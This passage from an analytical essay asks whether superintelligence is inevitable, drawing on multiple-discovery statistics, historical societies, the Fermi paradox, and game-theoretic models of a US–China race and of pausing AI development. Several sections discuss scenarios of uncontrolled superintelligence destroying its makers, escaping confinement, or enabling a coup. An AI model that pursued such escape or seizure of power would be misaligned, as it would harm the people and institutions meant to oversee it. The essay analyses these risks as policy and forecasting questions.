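Price's model is also too simple to fit Merton's data. In a Poisson distribution, the average can be calculated from the ratio of discoveries with three finders to those with two, or of those with four to those with three, and every such pair should give the same answer. Merton's cases give 0.9 for two and three finders, 1.3 for three and four, and 1.8 for four and five. More discoveries have many finders than the model predicts. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same long tail in four datasets, including 1,434 multiples that the psychologist Dean Simonton collected over a decade and 880 from a databank of protein structures.

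A long tail means that a few inventions are easy to find and attract many finders, while most attract few. This makes the average number of finders a poor guide to how many inventions people miss. Suppose that nine inventions in ten attract a third of a finder on average and the tenth attracts 27. The overall average is still three, but people miss about 64 per cent of all inventions, almost none of them popular ones, instead of the 5 per cent they would miss if every invention attracted three finders on average.

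Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, and that funding and institutions affect only how and when they come. Their method can't establish this. They use an index of how far a paper displaces the earlier work it builds on:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. When several papers with a high D have the same most-cited reference, Li and colleagues count them as versions of one discovery. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both displaced Kurt Gödel in this way. So did James Watson and Francis Crick on the one hand, and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling on the other, with Linus Pauling's mistaken model of DNA. But Watson and Crick had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs, so these were hardly independent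 finders. And the method starts from published papers, which leaves the top row of the table as empty as before.

The definition of a multiple also matters when reading *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), which classifies 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, the same people had spread their findings over several papers, while the other 34 refer to an independent counterpart.

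### Why finders arrive together

Scientists read the same journals, so their discoveries are less independent than the choices of Price's blindfolded men. Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, applied a Poisson model he devised with fellow computer scientist Ken Regan to theorems that two people proved at about the same time. The important problems he looked at had been open for about 25 years on average. If a second proof counts as independent when it comes within a year of the first, about 4 per cent of such theorems should have two independent provers. Lipton thought the true figure in his field was higher. Several readers explained that a problem stays out of reach until somebody supplies a new tool, which puts it within reach of everybody who has the tool.

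One reader gave the example of the HOMFLY polynomial, a way to tell knots apart. In the autumn of 1984, a mathematical journal received announcements of it within a few days from four groups that had worked independently, all inspired by recent work by Vaughan Jones. The reader added that mathematicians could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s. The discovery had been just as possible for some twenty years before anyone made it, which weakens a determinist's case that the four near-simultaneous discoveries show the idea was due.

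This weakens a related argument by Barnett and colleagues, that inventions come soon after their prerequisites. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years later, in 2022. But companies made so many chips partly because AI developers wanted to buy them, so people already trying to build AI helped bring about both the prerequisite and the invention.

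### How often there is a second finder

Lists of famous coincidences don't show how common multiple discovery is. Measuring that requires a sample of discoveries chosen without regard to whether they were multiple, and Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* A survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 implies that a rival publishes first on about 2.5 per cent of projects. Scientists deposit nearly every protein structure they find in a shared databank, and 2.9 per cent of these structures have more than one independent finder. The figure for patents is far lower, at about 0.02 per cent. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications.

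Clancy then asks what would happen if the only person working on an idea gave it up. If someone else finds it with a probability of 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. The inevitability claim, however, allows much more than twenty years. At the same rates, the chance that the idea remains unfound falls to between 5 and 13 per cent after a century, and below 2 per cent after two. Low rates of multiple discovery are therefore compatible with near certainty of eventual discovery, if the search continues at the same rate. But at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of missing the idea for a century is still 90 per cent.

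People also search harder for ideas they expect to matter. In the databank, the most popular family of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance each year of being found by someone else, the chance that nobody else finds it in twenty years is only 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge would survive the loss of almost any individual, but that minor ideas would not. Ideas are more likely to be lost when nobody can see their importance in advance.

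Superintelligence is now a popular idea, since several of the world's richest companies have declared it their goal. But reaching it requires a series of inventions, some of which may look unimportant until somebody uses them. If ten steps were indispensable, and each had a 12 per cent chance of going unfound for twenty years, the chance of avoiding any such delay would be about 28 per cent. In practice, researchers can often work around a missing step. Several people independently found the best-known step so far, backpropagation, which engineers use to train neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in 1974, and others arrived at versions of it in the 1980s before it became famous in 1986.

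A better test of convergence would be to split the scientific world in two and see whether the halves discover the same things. Wars have come close to this. Clancy reports that after 1914 the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and that the subjects of papers on the two sides grew less similar every year until the fighting ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans hardly touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before a Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

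Neither split lasted long enough to settle the question. In each, both sides started from the same textbooks, and some news always got through. American mathematics did not change dramatically when Soviet papers became freely available, which may mean that the most important results had already reached the United States or that Americans had found them independently. Separate communities seem to differ greatly in detail but less in the results everyone considers important.

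### What isolated societies had in common

Discoveries shared by societies that had no contact are better evidence than those shared by colleagues who read the same literature. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) describes one of the most impressive cases. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in formulas for sums of powers, appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki, published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli, published in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who looked for a connection concluded that the discoveries were probably independent, and found them more remarkable because no general trend in mathematics led to such a specific idea.

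The comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards is less impressive given what it leaves out. The Spaniards had ocean-going ships, iron, guns and horses, and they crossed the Atlantic while the Aztecs did not. Some of the similarities also reflect borrowing. Zero, for example, reached Europe from India through Arabic scholars. The comparison is between two hemispheres, each with a common stock of techniques, so it counts as a single case however many similarities the list contains.

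Convergence is strong for some techniques and weak for others. Farmers domesticated plants independently in several parts of the world, and people invented writing independently in at least Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. Barnett and colleagues also list the wheel, but Mesoamericans, who had no animals to pull carts, put wheels only on small figurines, as far as anyone knows. The Incas governed millions of people without wheeled vehicles or writing in the usual sense. They kept accounts on knotted cords, which looks like a different solution to the same administrative problem.

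A determinist can reply that the Americas were only late, and would have had carts, ironworks and steam engines in another few thousand years. This may be true, but we'll never know, because the arrival of the Spaniards ended their independent development. Contact with the rest of the world also interrupted nearly every other society that seems to have developed differently, before anyone could see where its development would lead.

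### Societies that stood still or lost techniques

China under the Song dynasty, which began in 960, is the usual example of an industrial revolution that did not happen. Its craftsmen printed with movable type four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, its soldiers used gunpowder, its sailors steered by the compass and its merchants paid with paper money. According to one much-disputed estimate, Chinese ironworks produced 125,000 tons in 1078, a level that Britain did not reach until the 1790s. Invaders took the northern half of the country in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest by 1279. These conquests cannot be the whole explanation, because China later recovered, grew far larger and remained highly skilled for another five centuries without industrialising. Historians disagree about the reasons. Some point to cheap labour, which left little incentive to replace workers with machines,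 and others to the distance between the coal and the richest cities.

Rome had engineers, capital and the ambition to take on large projects. At Barbegal in southern France, millers ground flour with sixteen waterwheels on one hillside. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun when steam escaped from it. Nobody developed the ball into an engine, and over the following centuries western Europe lost techniques that Roman builders had used routinely, including their methods of making concrete.

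The Song Chinese and the Romans clearly had curiosity and ambition. A defender of convergence will answer that they lacked prerequisites. Hero's steam-driven ball was a long way from a working engine, which needs accurately bored cylinders and some understanding of atmospheric pressure. The answer is fair but incomplete. Unless the defender also names the missing prerequisite and explains why people with those motives did not supply it in five hundred years, "the prerequisites were missing" only restates the fact that the invention did not come.

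Tasmanians lost techniques without any conquest or collapse. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools in the older layers of sites there, but none in layers from roughly the last 3,000 years. The bones of scaly fish disappear at about the same time. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much smaller set of tools than the people across the strait.

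In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population, which he put at about 4,000, had been too small to maintain the harder skills. In his model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of N. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and now and then a lucky or gifted learner does better than the teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

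Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the skill lost through imperfect copying, and the second is the skill the group gains because more learners produce a better best performer. Skill grows only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α eight times β, that threshold is about 1,700 people. For two skills that are harder to copy, with α nine and ten times β, the thresholds are about 4,550 and 12,400. A population of 4,000 would keep the first skill and slowly lose the other two, however intelligent and eager its members were.

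This explanation is controversial. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians stopped eating fish because seals and shellfish supplied more fat for less effort. If so, they made a sensible choice and lost nothing they needed. Others have found no consistent relation between population and the number of tools in other societies. The model also doesn't predict a similar loss in a world of eight billion people with printed books. But it does show that accumulating knowledge depends on how many people there are and how connected they are, as well as on their motives, and that a society can survive for thousands of years while its technology becomes simpler.

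The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has the best-known account of what changed in Europe. He argues that before about 1750, people often knew that a technique worked but not why. They could not tell which improvements were worth trying, so bursts of invention died out. Growth became continuous when knowledge of why things work and knowledge of how to make them began to advance each other. In his account, this took much more than curiosity and ambition. It required scholars who published their findings and talked to craftsmen, a culture that believed in useful progress, and a continent with many rival states, so that a thinker whom one ruler disliked could move to another state.

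These societies count against the everyday reasoning behind the inevitability claim. Curiosity and ambition have been common for as long as there have been people, but continuous technological progress is about 270 years old. The societies aren't direct counterexamples to the claim itself, because none was close to being able to build computers.

### Different destinations or different dates

Critics of determinism also argue that history depends on a small number of events and people. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported five American missiles on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov refused to consent when the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. If either man had acted differently, there might be no AI companies today. These critics say the growth of science also depended on accidents,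 perhaps even on the medieval Church's rules about marriage, which weakened the power of clans and made room for universities and guilds. They conclude that with so many chance events at every stage, technological histories should diverge over time.

The examples are good, but they show different things. A nuclear war in 1983 would have either destroyed society, which the inevitability claim allows as an exception, or interrupted its progress. After an interruption, whether superintelligence was ever built would have depended on whether the survivors started again. Movable type shows how much circumstances matter to an invention's effects. Chinese printers needed thousands of different characters and got less out of it than Gutenberg did with an alphabet. Yet people in China now print and type as much as anyone, so these circumstances delayed the result by centuries but didn't prevent it.

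Chance delays alone would change when societies reach a given stage, but wouldn't stop them from reaching it. If a society has to pass through 100 stages, and each takes ten years on average with a random variation of ten years (one standard deviation), the whole process takes about 1,000 years, give or take 100. Two such societies could easily finish a century or more apart. Mathematics has real examples of such gaps. Pappus found theorems about solids of revolution in about the year 300, and Paul Guldin found the same theorems, apparently independently, thirteen hundred years later, in the seventeenth century.

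To show that a society can miss a technology permanently, rather than just reach it late, a critic needs a case where a society kept doing research but never developed a very useful technique that was within its reach. History offers few clear cases, partly because contact between societies kept ending their independent development. But a random delay can become permanent if it lasts long enough for an unrelated event to change what the society is able or willing to do. For example, the society may use up its accessible fuel, or fall under a government that forbids the work and stays in power.

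Keller makes a similar point in *Water Above the Ocean*, using the determinists' own image. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Keller, who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, replies that gravity acts on all water, yet some of it is in mountain lakes and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. We cannot infer from a general tendency that a particular body of water will reach the bottom in any period we care about. The Amish have so far resisted the incentives of modern life, though they live in a country that has not, and that defends them.

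Keller also thinks that how an outcome comes about matters even if the outcome is inevitable. The United States, India and Canada were all going to leave the British Empire eventually, but Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, while Canada's was slow and peaceful. This is a reason to care about how superintelligence arrives, but it isn't evidence for or against its being inevitable.

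### One industrial revolution and "any society"

Sustained industrial growth started once, in Britain, and spread to other countries that copied it, bought it or had it forced on them. Japan industrialised quickly, but not independently, because the Japanese knew it could be done and hired foreigners to show them how. The two hundred countries that have factories therefore count as only one case as evidence of how often societies industrialise by themselves.

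Even this case is weaker evidence than it seems, because only people in an industrial society can ask whether computers inevitably lead to superintelligence. They would find an industrial revolution in their past whether one civilisation in two produced one or only one in a million did. The same selection effect weakens the argument from the evolution of intelligence.

The inevitability claim also starts at a later point, with societies that can build and improve computers. So far there has been only one, a worldwide society whose members read each other's papers. It has been at work for about eighty years and has come a long way towards superintelligence. That is good evidence about this society, but it shows only that one such society kept trying for eighty years. A claim about all such societies needs an argument that the pressures that keep this one going would also act on the others.

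### The silence of the sky

Other planets could in principle supply the missing cases. The galaxy contains billions of planets that might support life, many of them orbiting stars far older than the Sun. If technological civilisations were common, and usually built superintelligences that lasted and spread, we might expect to see signs of them, but astronomers have found none. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. One proposed solution is a "great filter", a step that almost no civilisation gets past.

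In an article on ScienceAlert, the astrophysicist Michael Garrett proposes that superintelligence is the filter. He thinks AI improves much faster than a species can settle other planets, so the danger arrives while everyone still lives on one planet. Competing nations might hand military decisions to AI systems, which could destroy the civilisation, including themselves. Garrett estimates that a technological civilisation typically lasts less than 100 years, roughly the time from 1960, when people could first exchange signals across interstellar distances, to 2040, when he expects superintelligence on Earth.

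He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations that astronomers could detect. Its simplest form is N = R × L, where R is how many such civilisations appear in the galaxy each year and L is how many years each lasts. If one appears every twenty years and lasts a century, only five exist at any time among more than 100 billion stars, and we should not be surprised to have heard nothing. If each lasted a million years, there would be 50,000.

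For Garrett's proposal to explain the silent sky, superintelligence must destroy its makers almost everywhere, and the machines must perish too. A superintelligence that outlived its makers might itself spread through the galaxy. With one new civilisation every twenty years, 50 million would have arisen in the past billion years, and a few exceptions that survived and expanded could be enough to break the silence. The lifetime of less than a century also comes from a forecast about a single planet, which has not yet come to the end Garrett describes.

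More importantly, Garrett assumes that superintelligence is inevitable. His filter works only if nearly all civilisations build it, and the silence is not independent evidence that they do. The sky would be equally silent if life hardly ever began, if most intelligent species resembled the Romans and never industrialised, if they destroyed themselves with older weapons, or if they learned how to build a superintelligence and decided not to. It would also be silent if superintelligences were common but did not expand. The silence does count against there being many civilisations, most of which build superintelligences that survive, expand and are easy to see. But a defender of inevitability can accept this and keep the claim, most easily by supposing that civilisations are rare.

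## Check whether rivalry makes restraint impossible

People find it much harder to drop a project that a rival may finish than one that serves only their curiosity. For this reason, Vinge thought a ban would only hand a rival the advantage, which he described in *The Coming Technological Singularity* as "economic, military, even artistic". He thought competition would defeat safety rules too, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and people would then prefer to build more dangerous machines.

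Vinge also believed that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined, and that it might wipe out humanity. If so, the first country to build one may gain nothing over its rivals, and leaders who understood this would have no competitive reason to take the last step. The competitive pressure has to come from the earlier steps, each of which makes a country richer or better armed. Nobody knows in advance which step will be the last, so a country could reach superintelligence by taking steps that each looked worthwhile. This version of the argument is stronger than Vinge's because it works even if nobody wants a superintelligence.

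### How competition can make technology look autonomous

The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how such pressure works in a 2015 article on technological determinism. Some earlier scholars, including Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, had written as if technology had a will of its own. Their critics studied particular inventions and found only people making choices, often without knowing where those choices would lead. Dafoe thought the critics were right about the details but had given up on explaining the long-term trends.

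His explanation, which he called military-economic adaptationism, starts with a new technology that most groups are free to ignore. Once one group gains an advantage by using it, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he agreed with a well-known saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". People choose each step, but the result is much the same whoever is choosing, so from a distance the technology seems to advance by itself.

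A technology can spread this way without making people better off. Dafoe mentions farming, which probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. But farmland feeds more people per acre than hunting grounds, so farmers could outnumber and displace their neighbours.

Japan shows how much military technology depends on rivalry. In the sixteenth century, while its warlords were fighting each other, Japanese gunsmiths made firearms in enormous numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns united the country and restricted foreign contact, military technology hardly changed for two centuries. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Defenders of inevitability can cite this ending, but it depended on foreign rivals, which a society with one government for its whole planet wouldn't have. The inevitability claim covers any society,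 so rivalry can't support it unless every advanced society stays divided.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that states adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed adoption when competition among states is stronger. They add that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. Most of the history behind Dafoe's mechanism therefore concerns copying technology that already works elsewhere, which is a different decision from building something new that might kill its builders.

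If a technology ruined the first group to adopt it but did no damage elsewhere, competition would discourage its use, since the other groups would see what happened and stay away. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no survivors to learn from it, so whether countries avoid building one depends on what their leaders expect beforehand.

### A race between two states

A simple game shows how much those expectations matter. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The winner of a race gains a prize V, and racing carries a probability p of a catastrophe that costs both states L. If both pause, nothing changes and both get zero. A state that races while its rival pauses does better than it would under a mutual pause only if

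(1 − p)V > pL

If the probability of catastrophe, p, is 50 per cent, the pause holds only if the loss is larger than the prize. At 10 per cent the loss has to exceed nine times the prize, and at 1 per cent, 99 times. So two leaders who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about racing, because one of them thinks it is less likely.

Now suppose a state is certain that its rival will race. If the two are evenly matched and the risk is the same whether one or both of them race, the state should race too, however large L is. Pausing does not reduce the risk, because the rival's machine could still cause the catastrophe, and it gives up an even chance of winning. The table shows one state's average results when the prize is 1, the loss is 12 and the risk is 10 per cent.

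| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −1.20 |
| Race | −0.30 | −0.75 |

Each state does best by matching its rival's choice, so mutual pause and mutual race are both equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Both prefer the mutual pause, but each will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too. With these numbers, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to pause. If the loss is 20 times the prize, the threshold falls to 29 per cent.

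The prisoner's dilemma, which people often have in mind when they call a race unavoidable, arises only when the loss is between 4.5 and 9 times the prize. In that range, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a mutual pause. Below 4.5 times, both prefer the race to a mutual pause. So anyone who says that rivalry makes restraint impossible is assuming something about how leaders compare the loss with the prize.

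The game leaves out the fear of defeat. If losing the race would harm a state as much as winning would benefit it, the temptation to break a mutual pause stays the same, because neither state loses the race while both are pausing. But misplaced trust does more harm. With a loss of 12, a state needs to be 75 per cent confident that its rival will pause before it does so itself, up from 60 per cent.

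It also matters whether racing makes both sides careless. If the risk is 10 per cent when one state races and 12 per cent when two do, a state that joins the race increases its own danger. It would then do better to pause, even while its rival races, if the loss were more than 22 times the prize.

### Unequal rivals and a pause that ends

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more detailed model, in which two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys. In one of them, between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The more capable state is more likely to win, and racing improves a state's chances.

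A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if W is 0, both benefit equally. C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured in safe wins, and σ is the amount of uncertainty in the contest. For two equal states, a mutual pause is stable if

C ≥ (W / 0.3) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

and a state prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

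C ≥ (0.85W / 0.3) · (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1

The table gives the results for the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Mutual pause stable if C exceeds | Pause whatever the rival does if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable, as in the simpler game. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds because a state has less to gain from winning the race and less to fear from losing it. More uncertainty also lowers them because speeding up improves a state's chance of winning by less. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about which one.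 Doubt about feasibility would reduce the expected prize and the expected catastrophe by the same proportion, so it would not change the choice between pausing and racing.

The results are less encouraging when one state is ahead. Racing gives a state a boost of 0.15 on the model's scale of capability. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If C is above about 1.4, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it would still have a 62 per cent chance of winning if the rival raced. But the rival will race against a pausing leader unless C is above about 3.6. When C is between those figures, the leader pauses and the rival tries to overtake it.

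These thresholds are surprisingly low compared with the simpler game, where a 15 per cent risk would require a loss of more than 5.7 times the prize. They are lower because states that pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues still develop superintelligence, but with maximum safety, and one of them eventually wins. Each state can therefore stop racing and keep a chance at the prize. This makes a temporary moratorium easier to defend as a matter of self-interest, but it doesn't count against the inevitability claim, because every outcome in the model includes a superintelligence. A state would be giving up much more if it expected the pause to be permanent.

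Roussel and colleagues think that conditions still mostly favour racing but may be changing, because more people now believe that losing control would be catastrophic. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, a declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence, mostly from Western countries in 2023 and 2024, shows growing concern. But the model depends on how leaders in both countries compare the danger with the prize, and polls of Americans are weak evidence of how those leaders think. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

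### Is the prize worth racing for?

The case for racing usually assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants this, and also that states are well informed and care most about their own survival, but argues that both assumptions count against racing.

An advantage is decisive only if it arrives too quickly for others to match it or to intervene. But a sudden jump in capability also gives engineers the least time to learn how to control the machine. If the machine could defeat the armies of great powers, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. Even a perfectly obedient machine would give a few people, perhaps the executives of one company or a group of security officials, the means to take over their own country. An American project that its advocates hope will defend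 democracy might therefore make a coup much easier. The project might also provoke an attack before it was finished.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. Their argument also requires that a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that holds back gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. But the numbers are only illustrative, and if a critic valued winning alone at 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma instead.

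They also give an example of how a state could rationally race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, it should go ahead. To change that decision, somebody would have to persuade the US government that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 per cent, or that its own project was more dangerous than it thought.

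Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to people who accept that superintelligence is dangerous but think it is too risky to stop while rivals continue. It is less convincing to someone who thinks the danger is small. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so a leader who puts it at one in a thousand can accept their logic and still race. Leaders may also accept a large risk if losing the race seems bad enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that risking nuclear war was better than losing to communism.

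Others accept the danger and see it as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China let the United States get that far ahead and the American government then used its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which has said it wants global dominance in AI, would do so. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader like the one Aschenbrenner describes is far enough ahead to pause, but the country behind it has every reason to keep going.

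### Is anyone racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China and the United States are yet in a race to superintelligence. Neither shows the secrecy and strict control of technology that marked the race for nuclear weapons. China does not seem, at least in public, to be trying to build superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which a government that believed it was in such a race would be unlikely to do.

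In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, the Cambridge professor Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same distinction. He thinks that China's AI strategy prioritizes long-term development, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that the story of China's race for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, describes how technology companies have repeated the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI.

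The story could still be true even though the companies profit from it. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, with over 53 billion dollars of investment. A government that was racing in secret would also have good reason not to talk about it. But there is much less evidence of a Chinese race than American politicians often assume.

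In an assurance game, a false belief about the rival can be enough to start a race. If each state will hold back only when it is at least 60 per cent confident that the other will too, a campaign that lowers this confidence to 50 per cent makes racing the better choice for both, though neither wanted to race. Something like this happened during the Second World War, when scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. The German army gave up on a large bomb programme in 1942. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, but the American project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of it. By then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union.

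If the real race is among American companies, voluntary restraint becomes harder but enforced restraint becomes easier. A company gets most of the profit from a successful system but bears only part of the damage from most accidents. At a 10 per cent risk, a company that bore the whole loss would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone if the total harm exceeded nine times its prize. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, the harm has to exceed 90 times the prize. Companies are therefore unlikely to stop voluntarily. But they all answer to a government that can make the same rule for all of them, whereas two rival states have no government above them.

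### Technologies that people have given up

Barnett and colleagues say that, in general, restraining a technology is easy when a substitute works about as well and costs little more, but that restraint fails when the technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage they can't get any other way.

Nuclear power is their example of the easy case. Americans nearly stopped building reactors, but they could get electricity from coal, gas and hydropower instead. This fits the rule, but it is a weak test because about thirty countries still run reactors and nobody tried to prevent nuclear power from existing at all.

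Nuclear weapons are their example of the hard case, because no conventional weapon is a close substitute. Nine countries have them, but more than 180 do not, including many that could build them within a few years. South Africa dismantled the six it had built, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Some of this restraint still fits the rule, because countries such as Germany and Japan have an American promise of protection as a substitute. But these successes mostly limited the spread of a weapon that already existed, so they offer little reassurance about superintelligence, where the first one built may be the one that matters.

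The same limit applies to the determinists' other examples. Catholic monarchs failed to control printing, Britain failed to stop its industrial machinery from leaving the country, and the United States gave up its restrictions on strong encryption within a few years. In each case the invention already existed, and the authorities were trying to contain designs that people could copy or smuggle. These failures show that a superintelligence would be hard to keep to one country, but they leave open whether a country could refrain from building the first one.

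Human cloning is a better test, since people stopped before anyone is known to have cloned a person. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. There is no obvious substitute for copying a great physicist. Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. They answer that a clone would take decades to become useful to a country, and that one generation is too short a time to judge. This is reasonable, but it means that the lack of a substitute defeats restraint only if the advantage also comes soon.

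Of the four cases, biological weapons are the closest to an uncontrolled superintelligence, but Barnett and colleagues do not discuss them. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and most countries have since joined a 1972 treaty that bans such weapons completely. The United States had an excellent substitute in nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that joined had no nuclear weapons, but they still gave up little of military value, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them. If leaders thought that they couldn't control a superintelligence either, they would regard it as a poor weapon rather than a prize.

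But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet leaders evidently thought these weapons were worth having, even though the Americans had given theirs up and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads. So the rule fails here in the opposite direction to cloning, because the Soviet Union had a good substitute and still refused to hold back. States can also disagree about whether a dangerous technology is useful, and one state that thinks it is useful is enough to break the restraint.

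Four cases can't establish a rule, and this rule is hard to refute because when people give up a technology early, nobody finds out how large its advantage would have been. A determinist can always say that it was probably small. For superintelligence, the main question is whether something safer would do nearly as well. Katzke and Futerman think it plausible that several narrow systems, each superhuman in its own field, could bring economic benefits similar to those of a general one. Barnett and colleagues disagree, arguing that a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without anyone present. They are probably right that full automation would be more profitable than tools for human workers, but neither a cleaning robot nor a program that designs drugs is a superintelligence. If specialised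 systems could do most jobs, much of the economic pressure to build superintelligence would disappear, though the military pressure might remain.

### How many would have to hold back

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. A few other American companies and several in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are close enough that they would soon take the lead if those three stopped. A voluntary pause would therefore need roughly a dozen companies to take part, nearly all of them in the United States or China.

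If developers decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back falls sharply as their number grows. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back for the next ten years. The chance that all do is 81 per cent with two developers, 59 per cent with five and 28 per cent with twelve. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. With that many, the chance would be about one in 2,000, though most of those projects never had the computing power to matter. Rendall and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for this problem, in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone because any one of them can go ahead.

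Real decisions are linked. If one company breaks a pause, the others have a reason to follow, which lowers the odds of restraint. But a government can greatly improve those odds by stopping all the companies in its territory at once. If Washington and Beijing both acted, the number of decisions that matter would be closer to two than to twelve.

The gap between the leaders and their followers gives a rough idea of what the leaders could achieve by holding back on their own. The best-measured followers are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

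If the leading companies stopped today and everyone else continued at the same speed, somebody would reach today's frontier within a few months and then pass it. The delay could be somewhat longer, because the leaders have stronger models they have not released, and because the followers learn from the leaders' products and published methods and might slow down with nobody ahead to copy. Even so, a pause by the leaders alone would hardly matter to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, since that claim allows centuries for it to be built.

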